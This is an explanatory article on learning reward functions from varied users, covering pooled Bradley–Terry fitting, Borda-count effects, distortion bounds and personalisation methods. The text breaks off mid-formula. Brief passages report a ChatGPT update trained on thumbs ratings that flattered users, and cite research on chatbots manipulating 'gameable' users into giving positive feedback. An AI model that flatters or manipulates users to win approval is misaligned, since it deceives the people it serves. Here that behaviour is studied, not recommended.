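# Learning rewards from atypical users, and when the learned behaviour becomes unpredictable

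## How a system infers what a population of users wants

Reward learning is a family of methods by which a computer system infers what people want from what they do, choose, say or rate, so that programmers don't have to specify it in advance. Chatbot developers depend on these methods. They gather feedback from many people, estimate what those people value, and train the system to act accordingly. Most users of a product may want much the same thing from it, while a few want something else, click in unusual ways, or are easily swayed by flattery. How the system treats those few depends on the details of each step between the feedback and the finished behaviour.

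### Reward functions and policies

A reward function gives a number to each outcome or course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. For an assistant that can answer written questions briefly or in detail, one user's reward function might give 2 to a detailed answer and 1 to a brief one. A policy is the rule the assistant uses to choose what to do in each situation, such as "answer in detail unless a yes or no will do". Training is the search for a policy that earns a high reward.

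Programmers can write a reward function by hand, and for simple tasks they do. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how this tends to go. The designer starts with a simple stand-in for the user's goals, the system finds an easy, unintended behaviour that scores well on it, and the designer adds a complication and tries again. For example, a rule that gave our assistant a point for every fact it mentioned would soon produce very long answers. Reward learning replaces the hand-written rule with an inferred one.

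People disagree about whether answers should be brief or detailed. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed chatbots side by side and vote for one. Accuracy mattered most to voters, but they also differed in their preferences for style, including length and the use of tables. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the chatbot that best suited the average user was not the best one for 53% of users.

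### From feedback to behaviour

People can give feedback by choosing between two answers, pressing thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, or demonstrating the task by writing a good answer themselves. Paid raters supply most of the paired choices, and ordinary users supply the thumbs ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that thumbs ratings appeal to companies because they are free and keep arriving, and because pleasing users is good for business.

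To infer a reward function from this feedback, a developer needs a model of how people choose, meaning an assumption about what a person with given wishes would probably do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one kind of model covers nearly all the forms of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which people choose better options more often, though not always. In a paired choice, the options are the two answers on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the things the person could have done instead. The options are less obvious for a thumbs up or down. Drawing on earlier experiments, Jeon and colleagues note that people reward and punish a system according to how well it did relative to what they expected, so a user who gives a thumbs down is comparing the answer with the one they expected. The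 same detailed answer can get a thumbs up from someone who expected little and a thumbs down from someone who expected a lot.

For paired choices the usual model is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A and r(B) for the reward of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where e is about 2.718. With a reward of 2 for the detailed answer and 1 for the brief one, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. So a user with this reward function picks the detailed answer roughly 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give a coin toss, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 in 100. Only the difference counts: rewards of 102 and 101 would predict exactly the same choices.

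To fit a reward function, the developer uses the formula in reverse, looking for the rewards that would have made the recorded choices most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the standard method. If detailed answers won 73% of a large number of comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1. If they won 60%, it is about 0.4. In a real system, a neural network assigns rewards to millions of possible answers, including ones nobody has compared, by generalising from those that people did compare.

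The last step is to train the policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this step for ChatGPT. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the company scores them with its reward signals, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard solution, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives brief and detailed answers equally often, the detailed answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.25, the odds become e^4, or about 55 to 1. The assistant then answers in detail 98% of the time, although 73% of the feedback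 favoured detailed answers. The majority may want this, but users who prefer brief answers will rarely get them.

### User types and the prior

The arithmetic so far assumed that everyone who voted has the same reward function, and most working systems assume this too. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual practice to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of everybody's.

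We need user types to describe people who differ from the average. Shirali and colleagues sort people into types with one reward function each. Two people with the same wishes may still click differently, so here a user type is a group of users who share both a reward function and a way of giving feedback. An atypical user is someone whose type makes up a small share of the population, or whom none of the system's types describes.

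The worked examples from here on use one population, in which 95% of users are typical. They want detailed answers, and their feedback shows it in the ordinary way. The other 5% are atypical, so 1,000 users would include 950 typical users and 50 atypical ones.

A system that distinguishes types also needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the types (or to possible environments) before it has evidence about the case at hand. With an accurate prior, the assistant starts with probabilities of 0.95 for "typical" and 0.05 for "atypical" for each new user. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, according to how well each type predicted the user's feedback. But if a developer leaves a type off the list, that type has a probability of zero, and no amount of feedback will raise it.

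### Three ways of being atypical

The 50 atypical users might be unusual in quite different respects.

- **Rare preferences.** They want something that most users don't, such as brief answers. A rare preference can matter a great deal to the person who has it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of the feedback favours other content over information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes that information scarcer, and the poorer students who relied on it lose far more than the rest gain.
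- **Rare expression.** They want detailed answers like everyone else, but their feedback comes out differently. One user presses thumbs down on good answers because she expected excellent ones. Another picks whichever answer he can finish reading before his train arrives.
- **Rare susceptibility to influence.** They want detailed answers and usually say so, but the right kind of pressure or flattery can win their approval for something worse. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful means can lead them to give positive feedback.

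The assistant should treat three kinds of atypical user differently. It should give brief answers to a user who has a rare preference for them. It should give detailed answers to a user who expresses a common preference in a rare way, even though her clicks suggest she prefers brief ones. For a user whose feedback can be gamed, it should also discount any approval that flattery produced.

Suppose each of the 1,000 users compares one detailed answer with one brief answer, and the record shows 950 votes for detail and 50 for brevity. The 50 votes may not be evidence of atypical users. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two options reveal the overall balance of opinion but very little about what lies behind it. By its formulas, the record fits three different populations equally well. In the first, 50 people always choose the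 brief answer and the rest always choose the detailed one. In the second, all 1,000 people are identical, and each picks the brief answer one time in twenty on a whim. In the third, 900 people always choose detail, and the other 100 have no preference but choose at random because they have no way to record a tie.

A developer can separate these cases by putting the same comparison to the same people twice. Nobody switches in the population with 50 firm dissenters, while 9.5% switch in the population of identical people and 5% in the one with 100 coin-tossers. A "no preference" button would identify the coin-tossers directly. But real people's answers are noisy, and developers seldom have much data on any one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of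 75 comparisons. That sample is small, but a larger study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), also found individual preferences hard to measure. Ratings by 1,396 people showed stable personal differences in how much weight they gave to length, but a typical record of six conversations gave only a poor estimate for any one person.

Suppose the developer asks the 50 users again and they make the same choices. They are then atypical, but asking again doesn't show in what way. A user might choose the brief answer every time because they want brevity, because they always choose in a hurry, or because the brief answer always flatters them.

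Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this difficulty is general. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns wishes into actions. Given a suitable planner, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. A user who wants brief answers and chooses what she wants behaves exactly like a user who wants detailed answers and reliably chooses the opposite. Watching her for longer can't distinguish the two accounts, because they always predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd accounts are simpler than both. The system therefore also needs an assumption, from outside the data, about how people's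 choices relate to their wishes.

For typical users, that is less alarming than it sounds. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people mostly choose what they want, which is true of most people most of the time. But the 50 atypical users may be atypical because this assumption fails for them, and it is hard to check with so few people. A system that takes their clicks at face value will classify all of them as preferring brief answers, which is right for some of them and wrong for the others.

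### Learning before use and learning in use

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes offline learning from human feedback, which uses only data collected beforehand, from online learning, in which the developer keeps collecting new preference data during training. In the simplest offline case, the developer fits the reward function, trains the policy and releases a system that no longer changes. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual approach for language models and criticizes it because the released model doesn't learn from how people use it.

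Some companies have closed that gap. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its coding model on paying customers' reactions. Cursor turns what users do after each suggestion into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. OpenAI's practice in spring 2025 was somewhere in between. It added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for one of its periodic updates, found that the new version flattered people, and began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

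A system that stops learning at release may treat an atypical user badly, but it will keep treating her the same way, and a patient tester could have found out how. If a system keeps learning during use, its answers affect the feedback it gets, and therefore what it learns next.

Ideally, the assistant would recognise what each of the 50 users wanted. A tolerable outcome would be for it to give them the same detailed answers as everybody else, which would mildly and predictably disappoint some of them. Other outcomes are harder to predict because they depend on a detail of the prior, the choice model or the order of events that nobody chose with these users in mind. When does such a system serve a rare user sensibly, and when is its behaviour unpredictable?

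## One reward function for everyone and what it does to a minority

Most developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward function to them. Consider again the detailed answer (A) and the brief answer (B). Typical users, 95% of the population, prefer A by 0.5 in reward. The atypical 5% prefer B by 20, perhaps because a concussion has left them unable to read more than a line or two.

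### What the pile of votes measures

The Bradley–Terry formula converts these differences in reward into choice probabilities. A typical user picks A 62% of the time, and an atypical user picks it about twice in a billion comparisons. Across all comparisons, A's share is 0.95 × 0.62 + 0.05 × 0, or about 0.59. A single reward function has to reproduce that share, which requires a reward difference of 0.37 in A's favour.

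Averaged over the whole population, A's advantage to typical users is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and B's advantage to atypical users is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. B is therefore better on average by about 0.53, but the system learns that A is better.

The fitted reward matches the average probability of choosing A, so once atypical users pick B almost every time, a stronger preference for B barely changes it. If they preferred B by only 2, A's share would be 60% instead of the actual 59%. At that actual share, with the same penalty strength as before (β = 0.25), a policy trained on the fitted reward gives A, the detailed answer, 81% of the time, while one trained on the average reward would give it 11% of the time. By average reward, B becomes the better answer once atypical users exceed 2.4% of the population, but the fitted reward doesn't favour B until they reach about 20%.

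This can happen even to a sizeable minority. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% prefer an option by 1 unit and the other 30% are against it. The fitted reward favours the option however much the 30% would lose.

The figure of 20 needs careful interpretation because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference measures how reliably someone chooses one answer over another. Someone who always picks the answer with British spelling would also have a large difference, even if American spelling barely bothered them. Saying that B is better on average assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to everyone, which comparisons can't confirm.

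Shirali and colleagues still argue for maximising the average reward when one policy must serve everyone. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so each person's rewards are known only up to an added constant. Changing that constant can change the result of some ways of combining people's rewards, such as maximising the reward of the worst-off type. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem, and the plain average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally.

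Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited anonymous comparisons can leave it undetermined which answer has the higher average reward, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of choice. Applied to the numbers above, one of their proofs replaces 99% of the population with people who don't care and toss a coin, and multiplies the reward differences of the remaining 1% by 100. The average reward stays the same, so B is still better by 0.53, but A now gets 50.45% of the votes. A larger multiplier, with correspondingly fewer people who care, brings the votes as close to even as one likes. The same method works on a population in which A is better, so a nearly even vote doesn't show which answer is better.

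### Pooling as a Borda count

With more than two answers, the fitted reward ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this in 2023 for reward functions fitted to pooled comparisons, assuming that every pair is equally likely to come up and that the reward function can take any shape.

Maximum likelihood sets the rewards so that each answer's predicted number of wins, summed over all its opponents, equals its actual number of wins. A higher reward means more predicted wins. So if all answers face the same mix of opponents, an answer that won more often than another must get a higher reward.

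*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red above green and green above blue, and the other three rank blue above red and red above green. Each cell of the table shows how many people prefer the colour on the left to the colour at the top.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Green** | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
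| **Blue** | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

Red wins with 7 points, although three of the five people like blue best, because everybody ranks red above green. Without green, blue wins 3 to 2. For a chatbot, whatever other answers happen to be in the dataset play the same role as green.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. If people always choose what they prefer, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile rank across each person's own ordering. An answer that someone ranks last counts the same whether it would ruin their day or slightly bore them. The college-admissions chatbot drops the Pell Grant because the count doesn't reflect how much the information matters to the few who need it.

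Siththaranjan and colleagues find that pooling ranks answers by average reward if, roughly, people's disagreements have the same size and shape for every answer. Ordinary differences of taste may come close to meeting this condition, but a small group with an intense view about one answer violates it.

A single reward function can also fail the majority. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of users reading summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, so training favours a length that no group strongly prefers.

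Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related effect in a real dataset from the chatbot developer Anthropic, which had collected one set of comparisons from raters who judged which answer was more helpful and another from raters who judged which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each set and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness ratings and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined model had to use a single score for each answer to reflect both standards, which conflict on jailbreaks.

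### Trying to recover the average

Anonymous votes carry no record of who cast them, and Shirali and colleagues asked how much of that information a developer needs. Even two judgments from the same person help, because with enough such pairs a developer can estimate how widely people's rewards differ and adjust the fit accordingly. But the adjustment is an approximation that works when disagreement is moderate. In the worked example, even with the true average and spread of rewards, the approximation predicts that A will get 97% of the votes, when A actually gets 59%.

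A developer with more resources could ask a member of every type to judge every pair, then keep only the pairs on which they all agree. This recovers the average reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person's odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the power of the difference between their rewards for A and B. The odds of a unanimous verdict for A rather than B are the product of everyone's odds. Multiplying powers of e adds the exponents, so the developer can infer the sum of everyone's reward differences from the unanimous verdicts, and dividing by the number of people gives the average.

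Using only unanimous comparisons wastes a lot of data. In the worked example, a panel of 19 typical users and one atypical user represents the population. B has the higher average reward, and when the panel is unanimous, it favours B by about 36,000 to 1. But the panel is unanimous only about once in 110 million comparisons.

Direct alignment methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the policy straight from the comparisons without fitting a reward function. A method is consistent if it is sure to reach the right result given enough data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three user types, any consistent direct method has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree, and those are the comparisons that show how the types differ. A developer who wants to use all the data must either accept a method that may never find the best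 policy or give up direct training, for instance by fitting a reward function to each type and averaging them.

Shirali and colleagues ran an experiment with Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, and three simulated types of user with different preferences about length. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on pairs where all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. For policies trained directly, the same change raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains are modest, given that the method needs a label from every type of user on every pair.

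The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues needs no information about who voted. It picks the reward function that puts the more popular answer first as often as possible, without fitting the size of each majority as ordinary methods do. This finds the order of average rewards if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority and the average then always favour the same answer, even when the size of the majority is misleading.

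To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", simulated people each based on one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave each twin's survey summary to GPT-4o-mini and asked how likely that person would be to prefer one chatbot answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. From these probabilities they worked out each twin's reward function, which gave them a true average for comparison. They measured the angle between the learned reward and the true average, where 0 degrees means that both weigh the features of an answer in the same proportions and 90 degrees means that they have nothing in common. The angle was 63 degrees with ordinary fitting and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The learned reward picked the wrong answer on 12% of pairs with ordinary fitting and 8% with the sign estimator.

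The preferences in this test weren't exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. It wouldn't help the atypical users in the worked example, though, because the population's preferences there are very lopsided. 95% of people slightly prefer A, and 5% strongly prefer the alternative. A gets 59% of the votes, so the sign estimator would choose A.

### How much pooling can cost

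Economists who study voting measure this kind of loss as "distortion". Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the measure to preference training. They put each user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and define distortion as the best average reward any policy could achieve divided by the average reward of the trained policy. A distortion of 1 means that no policy could achieve a higher average reward. In the worked example, if each group's less preferred answer counts as zero, B yields 1.0 on average and A yields 0.475, so a policy that always gives A has a distortion of 2.1.

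How bad this can get depends on how sharply people's choices follow their rewards. Call the sharpness s, the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula between a user's best possible and worst possible answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible answers. If people pick the worst answer over the best 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. The proof uses a population much like the one in this section. A small minority gets the full reward of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, while the majority gets a little from every answer except that one. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every comparison is an even contest. The votes then give no hint as to which answer is special, although its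 average reward is 2.34 times that of any other.

An alternative called Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in a vote. For ordinary pooling, the guarantee is the square of the same expression, or about 5.5 at s = 4.6. That guarantee requires that the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently and that training doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the starting model. Developers usually do limit this, and the distortion of ordinary pooling can then grow exponentially with s. If certain answers tend to appear together in comparisons, the distortion has no upper bound. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion gets in one practical case, when the comparisons come from the same starting model that the developer goes on to train.

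Nash learning improves the worst case, but that doesn't necessarily protect a minority. If A and B were the only options, it would also pick A.

### When the rare type decides for everyone

So far the atypical users have lost out in a way that a developer who knew the numbers could have predicted. But pooling can also let the minority determine the decision. The exponential result of Gölz and colleagues relies on such a case, in which the minority is tiny. A similar example works with the 5% of atypical users.

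Suppose the assistant can answer in three styles: worked examples, a plain paragraph or a one-line reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, typical users value worked examples at 1, the plain paragraph at 0.22 and the one-line reply at 0. Atypical users value the one-line reply at 1 and the others at 0. Again, people pick their worst answer over their best 1% of the time. Now suppose the developer uses a larger model to write the answers that people compare, and that model writes worked examples a hundred times as often as either of the other styles.

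The plain paragraph and the one-line reply are then rarely compared with each other. They are mostly compared with worked examples, and usually lose. The one-line reply wins 5.9% of these comparisons and the paragraph wins 5.0%, because the atypical users choose the one-line reply nearly every time. The fitted reward therefore ranks the one-line reply above the paragraph. If the assistant being trained is too small to write worked examples, training pushes it towards one-line replies for all users. The average reward is then 0.05, compared with 0.21 for plain paragraphs. If the dataset had contained equal numbers of all three styles, the paragraph would have ranked above the one-line reply.

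The result depended on which answers the developer showed people, even though nobody changed their mind, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could matter, using 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They estimated rewards for political groups from the survey answers and calculated the rankings that pooled comparisons would produce under different mixes of options. The ranking could change in 306 of the questions, or 20%, and the top choice could change in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the mix was enough to change the ranking. These figures are calculated from a model of choice applied to opinion polls, but they suggest that the problem is common among ordinary disagreements.

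Topics can shift the balance in the same way, because volunteers don't spread their feedback evenly over everything a chatbot talks about. In the example of answers A and B, the atypical users might be especially keen to rate answers on one topic, such as head injuries. For that case, the table shows the reward that fitting to the topic's feedback would produce, and how often the policy would give the detailed answer.

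| Ratings per atypical user, relative to a typical user | Atypical share of the topic's feedback | Votes for A | Fitted reward difference (A minus B) | Policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 5% | 59% | +0.37 | 81% |
| 5 times | 21% | 49% | −0.03 | 47% |
| 10 times | 34% | 41% | −0.37 | 18% |
| 20 times | 51% | 30% | −0.83 | 3% |

The population is the same in every row. When atypical users rate five times as often as typical ones, that is enough for the shared reward to favour brief answers, and at twenty times, a typical user almost never gets a detailed one. This change depends on how often people rate, not on how strongly they feel. B does have the higher average reward here, but if the atypical users preferred B by only 2, A would be better on average, by 0.475 to 0.1, and at ten times the ratings the fitted reward would still favour B.

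If the atypical users also ask most of the questions about head injuries, following their feedback serves the people who use the assistant for that topic. It causes a problem when the people who rate the answers differ from the people who ask the questions. The assistant might then be detailed on migraines and terse on concussion, for reasons no typical user could guess. A tester who had checked only the migraine answers would not know that the concussion answers were different.

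Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, trace this problem to the common practice of letting people write their own prompts and then rate the answers. Medical experts ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon, so a reward model may learn that niche topics call for jargon, even when a layperson is asking. They simulated the problem with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, treating the two standards as two groups of users who write different kinds of prompt, and labelled each rating with its group. When each group had rated only its own kind of prompt, the reward models predicted its choices on the other kind with just under 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the groups' prompts overlapped more. So labelling user types isn't enough if one type has given no feedback on a topic. The experiment doesn't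 show how unevenly different users cover topics in real products.

Real reward models also share parameters between answers, so fitting one comparison better can make the fit to another worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward functions that are a weighted sum of an answer's features. Its main result, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains it, is that fitting such a function in the standard way can rank answer A below answer B even when every person prefers A.

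### The case for pooling

Pooling does, however, prevent any single person from swaying the result much. If 1,000 users each vote once between A and B, one user can move A's share by only a tenth of a percentage point, however strong their feelings. Averaging rewards sets no such limit, so a single user who preferred B by 500 would outweigh all 950 typical users, who prefer A by 0.5 each, or 475 in total. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who exposed many of pooling's weaknesses, warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A shared policy is also useful where people ought to get the same answer. Shirali and colleagues mention cases in which a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than personal taste.

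Pooling also uses scarce data efficiently. Aouad and colleagues used an algorithm to sort their simulated users into two segments, each with its own reward function, and this estimated the average better than ordinary pooling did. With three or five segments the estimate got worse again, possibly because each segment had too little data, though the algorithm may also have divided people up poorly. The sign estimator, which pools everyone, did better than all of these versions.

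Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that can respond differently to different groups. The main term in their error bound for a group scales with one over the square root of the group's share of the population, so for a group of 5% it is about 4.5 times as large as for the whole population. Fitting a separate policy to every combination of groups would be far more wasteful, because ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with hardly any members.

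Their method avoids that split by learning from all users together while checking the result for each group. On people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning with one policy for everyone. The method requires the developer to name the groups in advance, and the system has to see which groups each user belongs to, for example from account settings or saved conversations. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the visible information about users is unrelated to what they want, no method can guarantee a group anything better than the limit for a single shared policy.

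## Working out which type of user is present

A user's clicks are also evidence about her type, and a system that distinguishes types can change its answers as it collects more clicks.

### Placing a new user

Bayes' rule is simplest in the form of odds. For each piece of feedback,

new odds of "atypical" = old odds × P(feedback | atypical) / P(feedback | typical)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose typical users pick the detailed answer 75% of the time and atypical users pick the brief one 75% of the time. A brief pick is three times as likely from an atypical user, so it triples the odds that the user is atypical, and a detailed pick divides them by three. If 5% of users are atypical, the odds start at 1 to 19.

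The table follows a new user as she picks more brief answers than detailed ones. The last column shows how often the policy gives her a detailed answer, with the same penalty as before (β = 0.25) and a starting model that gives both kinds equally often.

| Brief picks minus detailed picks | Odds, atypical to typical | Probability of "atypical" | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | 98% |
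| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% | 96% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% | 83% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% | 32% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% | 6% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% | 2% |
| 6 | 729 to 19 | 97% | 2% |

Without the penalty, a policy that maximises expected reward would give only detailed answers until the user's brief picks outnumber their detailed ones by three, and only brief answers from then on. The penalty makes this change more gradual, but about half of it still comes with the third pick, so the user sees two clicks with little effect and then a sudden switch.

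She may also wait longer than three comparisons, because an atypical user in this example still picks the detailed answer a quarter of the time. Getting three brief picks ahead takes her six comparisons on average. If everyone keeps rating, 1 typical user in 27, or about 35 of the 950, will also be three brief picks ahead at some point by chance, and the system will treat them as atypical until their later picks correct the mistake. Users of rarer types wait longer. A type that makes up 1% of the population needs a lead of five picks to pass even odds, and a type that makes up 0.1% needs seven.

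The switching point also depends on how strongly each type prefers its kind of answer. In the earlier example, typical users preferred detailed answers by 0.5 and atypical users preferred brief ones by 20. Brief answers then have the higher expected reward whenever the odds of "atypical" are above 1 to 40. The prior odds are 1 to 19, so every newcomer gets brief answers at first. As soon as a newcomer picks a detailed answer, which an atypical user almost never does, the system switches to detailed ones. With the same prior and the same rule, the system could start with either kind of answer, depending on the relative sizes of the two groups' rewards, which can't be determined from comparisons.

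Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clicks are independent once the type is known. If a typical user makes three brief picks one morning because she is late for work, the picks share a single cause. A system that counts them as three separate pieces of evidence will put the odds that she is atypical above even.

### Four ways to describe a user

Developers rarely have a list of types with known click probabilities, so the system has to learn the types from data. The main designs differ in what they assume a type looks like.

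The simplest design sorts users into a fixed number of clusters, as in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026). It takes a set of comparisons, each labelled with the person who made it, then learns one reward function per cluster and assigns each person to a cluster. The algorithm the paper adopts places each person in the cluster whose reward function makes their recorded choices most probable, ignoring how common that cluster is. This omission hardly matters for someone with thousands of recorded choices, but it matters a great deal for a newcomer. If the system sorted 1,000 new users this way after one comparison each, 86% of the people in the "brief" cluster would be typical users who happened to pick the brief answer.

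Variational preference learning (VPL), described in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), replaces the clusters with a continuous description of each user. A neural network called an encoder takes a few comparisons from one user and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers. These numbers are a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which helps to explain what people do. A second network, the reward network, takes an answer and the numbers and outputs the user's reward for that answer. The policy also takes the numbers, so it can behave differently for each user. The encoder and the reward network are trained together to predict some of a person's choices from the numbers inferred from her other choices. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a prior unless the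 evidence justifies moving it.

Because the encoder outputs a distribution rather than a single guess, the system can work out which question would narrow it most. If all types would answer a comparison the same way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer gives no information about the user's type. In a simulated control task, Poddar and colleagues achieved the same performance with half as many questions by choosing informative ones.

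Poddar and colleagues ran their language experiments on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. With two users, one choosing only by helpfulness and the other only by honesty, VPL predicted 75% of choices and a single reward function predicted 50%. With four such users, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed most of the pairs on which all the users agreed, and each user answered two to eight questions from a fixed set, a kind of survey that real users seldom fill in before asking for help.

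Another problem with VPL was that its learned rewards were much larger for some values of the latent variable than for others, which disrupted policy training. Poddar and colleagues fixed this by replacing each answer's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to others. This average is a Borda count for a single user, so it also limits the influence of a strong preference.

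A third design describes each user as a mix of prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences that the system learns from everybody's data. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each user weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a user might be 80% one prototype and 20% another. For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. The number of comparisons it needs from her then grows with the number of prototypes, which can be small, rather than with the much larger number of dimensions that describe an answer.

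Chen and colleagues tested this on a version of Reddit TL;DR, a collection of paired summaries of Reddit posts, labelled so that a majority of users always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter one. A model with two prototypes, given ten comparisons from each new user, predicted their choices with 92% accuracy. A competing method that learned a separate description of each known user was 91% accurate on those users but only 55% accurate on new ones, because it treated all new users alike.

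Barreto and colleagues learn a set of shared reward features and give each user personal weights on them:

reward for user h = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

If one feature is length, its weight is positive for a typical user and negative for an atypical one. Negative weights let the system describe someone who dislikes what every rater liked, which a mix of prototypes can't always do. Fitting the weights to a new user is also statistically easy, because the features stay fixed.

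To test this, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and simulated users who either liked or disliked each one, which allows 8,192 different users. After ten comparisons from each of 500 users who were not in its training data, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in their prompts. The simulated tastes were arbitrary, which may have made them harder for a language model to predict than real ones.

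In a comparison directly relevant to rare preferences, they took a model trained on everyone's pooled choices, without labels for who had made them, and then fitted personal weights to its features. It did no better than a model with no personalisation. Pooled training had lost the distinctions along which users differed, and the personal weights could not recover them. A developer who wants to serve atypical users therefore can't simply add personalisation after pooled training.

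### Users outside the learned range

All four designs find the best available description of a user, even if none is good. Suppose a system with two prototypes has learned that some people want answers of 50 words and others want 400. A mix of the two can describe anyone in between. A user who wants ten words falls outside that range, so the system uses the nearest prototype, the 50-word one. Her answers are slightly longer than she would like, which anyone who knew the prototypes could have predicted.

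A user might have no view about length but be unable to use tables because her screen reader garbles them. Neither prototype covers tables, but the system still fits weights to her choices. If tables mostly appear in long answers, it will treat her as someone who wants short ones, and give her 50 words when she would have been happy with 400 words of plain text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalise to users outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest that a system could keep learning new prototypes. Reward features have a similar gap for any preference on which the raters never differed.

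The learned range depends on who supplied the data. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how far a reward model's error across the whole population can exceed its error on the training data. With many raters, the bound is roughly proportional to

√((W/n + B) / m)

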